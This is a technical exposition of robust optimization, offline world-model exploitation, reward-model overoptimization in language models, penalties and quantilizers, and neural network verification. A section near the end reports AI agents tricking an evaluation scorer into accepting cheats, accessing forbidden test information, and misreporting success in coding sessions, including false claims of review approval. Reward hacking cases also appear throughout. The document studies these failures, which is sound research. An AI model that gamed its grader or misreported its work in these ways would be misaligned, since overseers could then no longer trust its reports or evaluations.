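Iyengar tested this protection on random problems in which the agent must decide when to stop. With sets at a 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were right, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. Iyengar calls these experiments preliminary and suggests that the loss is small because the two policies differ in only a few critical states.

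MOPO's penalty is a cruder version of the same idea. If P(s, a) contains every distribution within u(s, a) of the model's, taking the minimum lowers the average of V by at most u(s, a)/(1 − γ). MOPO's theoretical penalty always subtracts this maximum, while the robust equation subtracts less wherever the possible next states have similar values.

### Errors that are linked across states

The robust equation finds the worst case for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the probabilities for one state and action do not restrict those for any other. Researchers call this condition rectangularity because the set of possible models is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

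Iyengar uses an urn to show what can go wrong. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its color. A bet that pays $90 if the ball is red is worth $30 on average, whatever the mix of blue and green.

The robust equation works backward from the second announcement. If the ball isn't green, the worst case is that the other 60 balls are all blue, which makes the chance of red one third and the bet worth $30 at that point. At the first announcement, the worst case is that all 60 are green, which makes the chance that the ball isn't green one third. The equation therefore values the bet at a third of $30, or $10, although no single urn could make it worth so little.

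Errors in a learned world model are often linked across states. If a robot's model has the wrong friction for a floor, the model is wrong in every state where the robot touches that floor. Treating these errors as independent allows a worst case in which the same floor is slippery when the robot needs grip and sticky when it needs to slide.

A weaker form of rectangularity allows the uncertain transition probabilities of actions in the same state to be linked. Grand-Clément's notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), give an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. If p is completely unknown, choosing by a coin flip reaches the good state half the time. A method that treats the two actions as independent assigns both a worst-case chance of zero. The notes explain how to solve problems of this weaker form efficiently too,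 though the best policy may have to randomize.

Without any rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems. The best policy may also have to randomize and depend on everything that has happened so far. A modeler who applies the robust equation anyway solves the problem for a larger, rectangular set that contains the real one. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) warns that the resulting policy is too conservative and may do badly on new data.

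Grand-Clément also covers several special cases between these extremes. One, called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", limits how many states can depart from the estimates, much as Bertsimas and Sim's budget limits the number of wrong coefficients.

### When caution costs too much

A penalty can sharply reduce performance, as the hopper's medium-expert records show. Expert runs made up half of these records, and simple imitation scored 111.9. The model without a penalty scored 56.0 and MOPO only 23.7, so here the penalty more than halved the planner's score. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when its data contain it. In theory the penalty should not prevent expert performance, because the model ought to be accurate where the expert went, but a poor estimate of uncertainty can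 make the expert's own states look dangerous.

Some of the loss comes from gaps in the records rather than from excessive caution. Kidambi and colleagues prove that when the best policy visits states missing from the records, there are some problems where every offline method must fall well short of that policy. The quality of the records therefore matters: MOReL's hopper earned 3,642 points when it learned from a partly trained policy's records and 2,354 when it learned from a random policy's.

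### Looking again before the next move

An agent that can observe the results of its actions can carry out the first few steps of a plan, check the resulting state, and plan again from there. Kellogg's planners did something similar when they fixed one month at a time. Suppose the error in a world model's prediction of a robot's position grows by one centimeter with each step. After a 20-step plan, the robot is 20 centimeters from where the plan puts it. If the robot instead observes its position and replans after every second step, it is never more than two centimeters from where its current plan puts it.

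Replanning corrects the state but not the model. If a robot arm's model predicts that a grasp that misses the cube will pick it up, the arm can observe the miss, plan again with the same model, and miss again. Keeping the search near familiar actions can help. *Back on Track* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes a planner that steps in to bring a robot back to states from which its usual policy can finish the task. The planner's candidate actions stay close to those of the usual policy, which reduces exploitation of model errors without eliminating it. The planner executes only the first few actions of its plan before returning control. Its world model trains on sequences that grow from one step to 16, so it learns to predict from its own imperfect predictions.

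Replanning can also hide exploitation from people testing a planner. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* notes that most work on latent world models measures success over whole episodes with replanning. If a robot arm succeeds on its third attempt, the episode counts as a success, even if the first two plans relied on errors in the model.

An agent can retry a failed task with a cube, but not after a car crash. Some methods deliberately explore states where the world model is uncertain, and *SAFER* points out that in driving this means failing. Keeping the planner within the training data avoids such failures but rules out any improvement that lies outside that data. *SAFER* instead stages the failures offline, where an expert annotates them, and keeps refitting the model to the states the planner reaches on the road.

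## Language models trained against a learned reward

In most of the robot tests, the reward was a known formula and the agent had to learn what its actions would do. A chatbot's action has a known result, the text it produces, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers fit an objective, called the reward model, to people's judgments.

People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives every response a score r, and developers fit it so that response A beats response B with probability:

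```
1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))
```

A lead of one point means that people should prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%.

Developers then optimize against the scores in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In the loop outlined in a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the language model (the policy) produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy toward higher scores. A copy of the original model serves as a reference, and training subtracts a penalty for moving away from it:

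```
maximize   average reward − λ·KL

KL = average, over the policy's responses, of
     log(policy's probability / reference model's probability)
```

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence works like a soft trust region. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical. If the policy kept only responses that made up a hundredth of the reference model's total probability, in their old proportions, each would be 100 times as likely as before and the divergence would be the natural log of 100, or about 4.6.

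*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case from OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team accidentally optimized a language model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. The reward model gave unusually high scores to descriptions of wedding parties, and the language model came to steer its text toward a wedding whatever the prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly.

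### A gold model in place of people

Measuring this effect with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of the labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

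One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses according to the proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and the rise and fall are clear only in averages over many prompts.

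With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the average gold score, measured from its starting level:

```
best-of-n sampling        d·(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning    d·(α − β·log d)
```

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and β is smaller for larger proxies. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values:

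| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's divergence, but reinforcement learning also requires far more divergence for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

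"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the two constants to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy causes the optimizer's curse, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. But if the noise is independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, so the noise can't make the gold score fall. The fall in the gold score and most of β probably come from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

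Using a larger policy did not worsen the problem. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and so gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

### How far the data allow the search to go

Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still overoptimize and follow the same curve, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. That curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic one.

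Collecting new comparisons during training helps more. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the gold score after all k rounds is:

```
k · (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k))  =  d·(α − β·log d) + β·d·log k
```

The benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimization but brings diminishing gains.

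Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the divergence is at most K and people have made M comparisons, the average gain is at most:

```
σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))
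```

Here p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the data contain no information about any others, and the best of 2M normal draws is on average at most √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above the mean.

This makes it hard to fix a reward model by collecting more data. When data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Ten times as much data allows only 2.3 more units of divergence.

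Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Without noise in the labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the square root. Both studies measure agreement with a gold model, so neither measures the further error that arises if people's labels differ from what they really want.

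### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Made-up scores for three responses show how the rules differ:

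| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic, but only one model detects it | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Sound | 0.8 from all five | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Padded, and all five overrate it | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If only the first two responses are available, the mean rule selects the off-topic one and the two cautious rules select the sound one. If the padded response is also available, every rule selects it.

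In their experiments, a gold model again stood in for people, and the researchers flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. When they chose among up to 12,500 responses, the mean led to overoptimization, but neither cautious rule did. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

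Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used comparisons by real people and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. In a summarization test, summaries produced using an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

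Some errors survived even in the more varied ensembles. In one set of human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On another task, summaries doubled in length. When the aim was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that far from the training data, all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal the error.

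Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble of reward models grows, unbiased errors cancel and the policy approaches one trained on the true reward, but errors common to all the members remain. If the errors of any two reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 23% of the typical error, and no number of models removes more than 29%. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) suggests that a policy with the same pretraining as its reward model could exploit the blind spots they share, though this has not yet been tested.

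Taking the lowest score is robust optimization with an uncertainty set of five reward functions. It works as long as at least one of the five doesn't overrate the response. If all of them do, the true reward lies outside the set, as the true value did when the modeler allowed for 10% errors around a mistyped 0.3. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this rule on human data and found that it generally did worse than taking the mean. They also point out that uncertainty sets calculated from the number of comparisons cover only sampling error, not features that pretraining never taught the model to represent.

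### When a penalty on divergence works

A KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model, but it can limit how much damage its errors do. Call the proxy reward minus the true reward the error. A standard inequality, which Aouad and colleagues also use in their proof, gives for any policy:

```
average error under the policy
    ≤  λ·KL + λ·log(average of exp(error/λ) under the reference model)
```

Since the true reward is the proxy reward minus the error, it follows that:

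```
average true reward
    ≥  average proxy reward − λ·KL
       − λ·log(average of exp(error/λ) under the reference model)
```

The first two terms on the right are the training objective, and the last doesn't depend on the policy, so training with the penalty raises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the last term lowers that minimum by s²/(2λ).

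A weak penalty greatly magnifies the effect of errors in the learned reward. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/λ), where r is the learned reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. A response that scores one point too high becomes 7.4 times as likely as it should be, relative to other responses, when λ is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when λ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using a proxy can grow exponentially in this way.

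The penalty has had mixed results in practice. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it gave no better gold score at a given divergence than stopping the training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

### Rare responses with enormous errors

The guarantee above fails if the average of exp(error/λ) is infinite. This happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and almost no real improvement.

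Suppose the probability that the reference model's response scores more than t points too high is 1/t³. Consider a policy that produces such responses with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves as before:

| Error above | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
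| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.48 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.013 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the policy gives the reference model's ordinary answers 999 times in 1,000. Its average reward is still 1.5 points higher, entirely because of error, and the KL penalty is close to zero. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of one, a divergence of 0.013 could raise their average by at most 0.16. Increasing t and the extra probability can make the gain arbitrarily large.

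Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points, despite a large divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out sequences with even higher scores.

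Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, most likely because errors in real reward models depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except those of middling quality, where its errors are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 2. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, only one response in a billion has a true quality above 6, so almost every response that scores above 6 is a middling one with a large error.

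### A worst case over every correlated reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulator where some cars drive themselves, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. But a policy that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which lets highway traffic move freely and leaves the cars on the ramps stuck indefinitely.

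Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy penalizes chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, where w is how many times as often the new policy reaches a given state and takes a given action. To see why this works, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there. Then:

```
proxy  =  r·true + √(1 − r²)·error
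```

The error has mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy. Under the new policy its average is the reference policy's average of (w − 1)·error, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits to the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives:

```
true gain  ≥  ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·chi-squared) ) / r
```

This bound holds for every true reward with that correlation, so it is a robust guarantee over a much larger set than five reward models. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.5 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the divergence is 9 instead, the bound falls to −0.375, so the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain.

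A chi-squared penalty also works against the policies in the heavy-tail table, because their chi-squared divergence grows as their KL divergence shrinks. The penalty requires only that the errors have finite variance.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several settings. These are the true rewards, on a different scale in each row, and higher is better:

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
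|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In the insulin simulation, the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. To detect this drift, the penalty has to measure the states reached and not only the actions. Penalties on states and on actions are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, and chi-squared had a small advantage there.

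These figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't identify. Calculating the correlation r also requires the true reward.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes limiting the search itself. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's responses by score and samples one from the top share q, such as the top 1%, in proportion to the reference model's probabilities.

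A quantilizer makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference model, so its expected harm, by any measure, is at most 1/q times the reference model's. If one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses is harmful, a quantilizer with q at 1% returns a harmful response at most 1% of the time. A maximizer could return one every time if harmful responses score highest. The bound holds for any reward model, but it keeps harm low only if the reference model is rarely harmful.

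Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can return a harmful response only if at least one of the n samples is harmful, which is at most n times as likely as a single response from the reference model being harmful. So choosing the best of 100 responses is about as safe as picking one at random from the top 1% by reward.

A safe policy isn't necessarily useful. Kwa and colleagues analyze a policy that accepts any response scoring above a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer whose q is the share of responses that pass. Under their conditions for heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the reference model's level, by which point the high scores are nearly all error.

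The guarantee also weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes one action at a time. With q at 10%, a particular sequence of 20 actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this if the agent has a reference distribution of such plans that are rarely harmful.

### An agent can have beliefs about its grader

Gao and colleagues expected their curves to break down once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do. A solver can never do this, because its calculations include no information about the person who wrote the objective. A language model, however, has been trained on a great deal of text about how developers train and grade language models.

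*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Suppose researchers train a model on documents stating that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in Python. If the model starts to write them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore teach it that the grader rewards one thing and that users or developers want another. A reward-seeking model should then follow its beliefs about the grader.

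Agents can also try to influence the scoring process. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that OpenAI agents spent days trying to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

Most cheating is more ordinary. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solve a test by accessing information the test was not supposed to give them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions from real work, including false claims that a review agent had approved the code.

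Comparing models by how often they cheat is difficult. NIST used records collected for other purposes, so its benchmarks may cover different sets of models. NIST warns that its counts show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

Rare cheating is also easy to miss. A correct solver exploits a loophole like the one in the renewable energy target whenever doing so improves the objective, so a single run can expose it. But if an agent misreports its success in 2% of sessions, and the sessions are independent, someone who checks 50 sessions has a 36% chance of finding no misreports.

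## Which guarantees need convexity

A small number of checks can easily miss rare failures. For a convex problem, a theorem gives a sufficient number of checks, even if the solver uses the same cases to choose its plan. Convexity also lets a solver prove that no other plan scores higher, and often lets a modeler calculate exactly how badly a plan can fail. An agent that plans with a neural network, or writes its plan as text, starts without any of these guarantees.

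### Proving that no plan is better

The optimal Wyndor plan comes with a proof that anyone can check without trusting the solver. Multiply the Plant 2 limit by its shadow price of $150 an hour and the Plant 3 limit by its shadow price of $100, then add the two:

```
150·(2W) + 100·(3D + 2W)  ≤  150·12 + 100·18
300D + 500W               ≤  3,600
```

The left side of the second line is the profit, so no plan can earn more than $3,600. A plan of two doors and six windows earns exactly that. Every linear program with an optimal plan has a proof of this kind, and so do most other convex problems.

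Integer programs, in which some decisions must be whole numbers, are not convex, because the point halfway between one door and two is not allowed. Solvers prove that a plan is optimal for these problems by branch and bound. For example, the robust Wyndor plan for 10% intervals makes 1.45 doors and six windows and earns $3,436. If the factory has to finish whole products, the solver splits the problem in two. With at most one door, the best plan is one door and six windows, which earns $3,300. With at least two doors, even a plan with fractions of a window earns at most $3,191, so the solver can discard that half, having proved with two linear programs that $3,300 is the best possible.

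On a large problem, each half may need more splits, and the number of splits can grow exponentially. But the solver has a bound on the optimum at every stage. If it had stopped after the first half, it would have had a plan worth $3,300 and a bound of $3,436, so the plan would have been at most 4% below the optimum. An agent that writes several plans and keeps the one with the highest score has no bound on how much better another plan might be.

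### A search for the worst case can miss it

In a robust linear program, a formula called the robust counterpart gives the worst case exactly, because the constraint is linear in the uncertain data and the uncertainty set is convex. Neural networks usually have no such formula, so people search for bad inputs instead. The search starts at a random input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that makes the result worse.

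Suppose a small network predicts the overload on a power line from five sensor readings, each between 0 and 1:

```
s(z)      =  100·max(0, z − 0.70) − 200·max(0, z − 0.71) + 100·max(0, z − 0.72)
overload  =  max(0, s(z1) + s(z2) + s(z3) + s(z4) + s(z5) − 4)
```

The function s is zero outside the range from 0.70 to 0.72 and rises to a peak of 1 at 0.71. The overload is therefore 1 when all five readings are 0.71, and zero unless all five are between 0.70 and 0.72. Less than one part in 300 million of the possible combinations of readings meets that condition. Everywhere else the output is flat, so the search has no direction to follow. After a million random starts, it would almost certainly report a worst overload of zero.

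Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, planted errors like this. They trained 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 inputs each, to give the right answer throughout a box around each test point, except at one chosen place in some of the boxes. A search with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each, along with a second set of attacks, missed 206 of the 260 planted errors. In the two networks where they measured it, changing the inputs by less than 0.001 on average made the answer right again, so the bad regions were tiny. Ordinary training may leave fewer errors of this kind, but a search that finds none can't establish that.

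The problem gets worse when a solver also chooses the plan. Suppose the solver rejects every plan for which the search finds a failure. The remaining plans are either safe or have failures that the search can't find. If some of the unsafe plans score better on the objective than every safe one, the solver will pick one of them.

### Certifying a network

A verifier calculates an upper bound on the output. For the spike, a simple method takes the range of each term separately. As z goes from 0 to 1, the first term reaches 30, the second subtracts between 0 and 58, and the third reaches 28, so s is at most 58. This bound is correct but useless, since the real maximum is 1. The method treats the three terms as independent, much as a robust planner ignores links between states when it assumes rectangularity.

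The verifier can fix this by splitting the range of z at 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, which is another use of branch and bound. Within each of the four pieces, s is a straight line, so its exact range is easy to find. Five readings with four pieces each give up to 1,024 combinations, and a network with thousands of units can have far more.

An annual competition shows what sizes of network people now try to verify. These figures come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

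| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes |

The table lists networks that entrants attempt, whether or not they prove every property. The tasks are also narrower than the network sizes suggest. Some of the VGG-16 tasks let only one pixel change. The vision transformers have two or three layers because their designers considered normal vision transformers too hard to verify. The sentence classifier takes its 30 inputs from a much larger language model, which the proof doesn't cover. Chatbots are far larger than any network in the table.

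Progress is still quick. Checking each property of the aircraft networks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, Vibecheck took second place, and its developers had built that verifier in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Zhou, Shen and colleagues found that three well-known verifiers had wrongly claimed to have proved that some of the networks with planted errors had none. Two of the three relied on the same software library, which mishandled one type of layer until its developers fixed the bug. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one, but the organizers can catch a false claim of safety only if they know of a counterexample or another tool finds one. Ladner and colleagues add that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results,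 so the verdict on a case very close to a limit can be wrong.

Even a flawless proof shows only how the neural network behaves, not whether the task describes the world correctly. One set of tasks in the competition checks whether a network that proposes power grid dispatches could break the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance. The grid equations are part of the task, so the proof would not detect an error in them.

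### How many sampled cases are enough

*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) introduced the scenario approach, which avoids the search for a worst case. The modeler draws N cases at random, and the solver finds the best plan that works in all of them. The plan's risk is the probability that it fails in a new case. The modeler wants this risk to be at most ε and accepts a small chance β that an unlucky sample leads to a riskier plan. Unlike most chance constraints, the approach doesn't require knowing the distribution the cases come from.

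Suppose a town builds the lowest wall that would have held back each of N past floods. The highest of those floods alone determines the wall's height. The risk that a future flood tops the wall can exceed 5% only if all N floods stayed below a level that one flood in twenty exceeds. The chance of that is 0.95 to the power N, which is below one in a million for 270 floods.

The wall has one variable, and only one flood matters. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d samples matter. This follows from Helly's theorem: if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no common point, then some d + 1 or fewer of those sets have no common point. Here the sets are the N sampled constraints and the set of all plans better than the optimal one. They have no common point, because no better plan satisfies every constraint, so some d + 1 or fewer of them have none. This smaller group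 must include the set of better plans, since the constraints all share the optimal plan. The rest of the group, at most d constraints, is therefore enough to rule out every better plan. If the optimal plan is unique, removing all the other samples leaves it unchanged.

Now pick any d of the samples. If the plan they determine has a risk above ε, the chance that it works in all the remaining samples is at most (1 − ε) to the power N − d. Multiplying by the number of ways to pick d samples gives a bound on the chance of ending up with a risky plan. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced this with the best possible bound, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N:

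```
chance that the risk exceeds ε
    ≤  sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of  C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i)
```

The right side is the probability of fewer than d failures in N cases when each fails with probability ε. To keep it below β, it is enough that:

```
N  ≥  (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d)
```

With ten variables, a risk of 5% and a β of one in a million, this gives 953 samples. The simple formula gives more samples than necessary. At a β of one in 100,000 it gives 861, while the exact bound gives 581. Lowering β adds few samples because β appears only inside a logarithm, but adding variables raises the number much faster. With the same 5% risk and a β of one in a million, a problem with 1,000 variables, as many as PILOT4, would need 40,553 samples by the simple formula.

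### When every sample matters

The proof fails without convexity, because a constraint far from the chosen plan can still affect the solution by blocking a better plan elsewhere. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) gives an example in which each sample is a peak on a line, and the solver looks for the lowest point that lies above all the peaks. Removing a distant peak can open a lower valley there, and the solution jumps to it. The problem has two variables, but in 500 runs with 400 samples each, up to nine samples were needed to determine the solution.

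*A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) describes a plan that is just a list of every case in the sample. If no case ever occurs twice, the plan fails in every new case, however large the sample.

One variable is enough for nearly the same result. Suppose each case is a random ten-digit code, and the plan is the shortest decimal between 0 and 1 whose digits include every sampled code. For 953 codes, the plan needs at most 9,530 digits, since the codes can be written end to end. It therefore contains fewer than 10,000 of the ten billion possible codes and fails on a new code more than 99.9999% of the time, just as a program that passes its tests by storing the answers fails on new inputs. If the problem were convex, the formula with d = 1 would put the risk below 5% with near certainty.

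The convex formula can fail on a nonconvex problem even when only a few samples determine the solution. Garatti and Campi construct a problem in which two samples are always enough. With two samples, the formula gives at most a 19% probability that the risk exceeds 90%, but in this problem the risk is 100% half the time.

### Sampling guarantees without convexity

If there is a finite number of possible plans, |X|, a cruder argument works. A plan with a risk above ε passes N independent cases with a probability of at most (1 − ε) to the power N, which is less than exp(−εN). The chance that any of the risky plans passes is then at most |X|·exp(−εN). This is no more than β if:

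```
N  ≥  (1/ε) · ln(|X|/β)
```

The result covers every plan that passes, so the search that found the plan can be as poor or as strange as it likes. These are the sample sizes for the same ε and β as before:

| Possible plans | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| One plan, fixed before the test | 277 |
| Ten yes-or-no decisions | 415 |
| 100 yes-or-no decisions | 1,663 |
| A text of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 217,000 |

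The first row is ordinary testing on fresh cases, which is by far the least demanding option. It works for any kind of plan, as long as nobody used the test cases to choose the plan. If the plan fails and an agent revises it after studying the failures, those cases are no longer fresh.

Campi and colleagues' nonconvex theory judges the risk after the solver has finished. The modeler looks for a small group of k samples that gives the same plan as all N, for example by removing samples one at a time and solving again. With confidence 1 − β, the risk is then at most:

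```
ε(k)  =  1 − ( β / (N · C(N, k)) )^(1/(N − k))
```

The earlier argument applies separately to each possible k. There are C(N, k) groups of size k, and each has a chance of at most β/(N·C(N, k)) of producing a risky plan that passes the other samples. The chance that any group of size k does this is therefore at most β/N, and the total over the N values of k from 0 to N − 1 is at most β. When k equals N, the bound is 100%, which is correct for the list of codes if every code is necessary.

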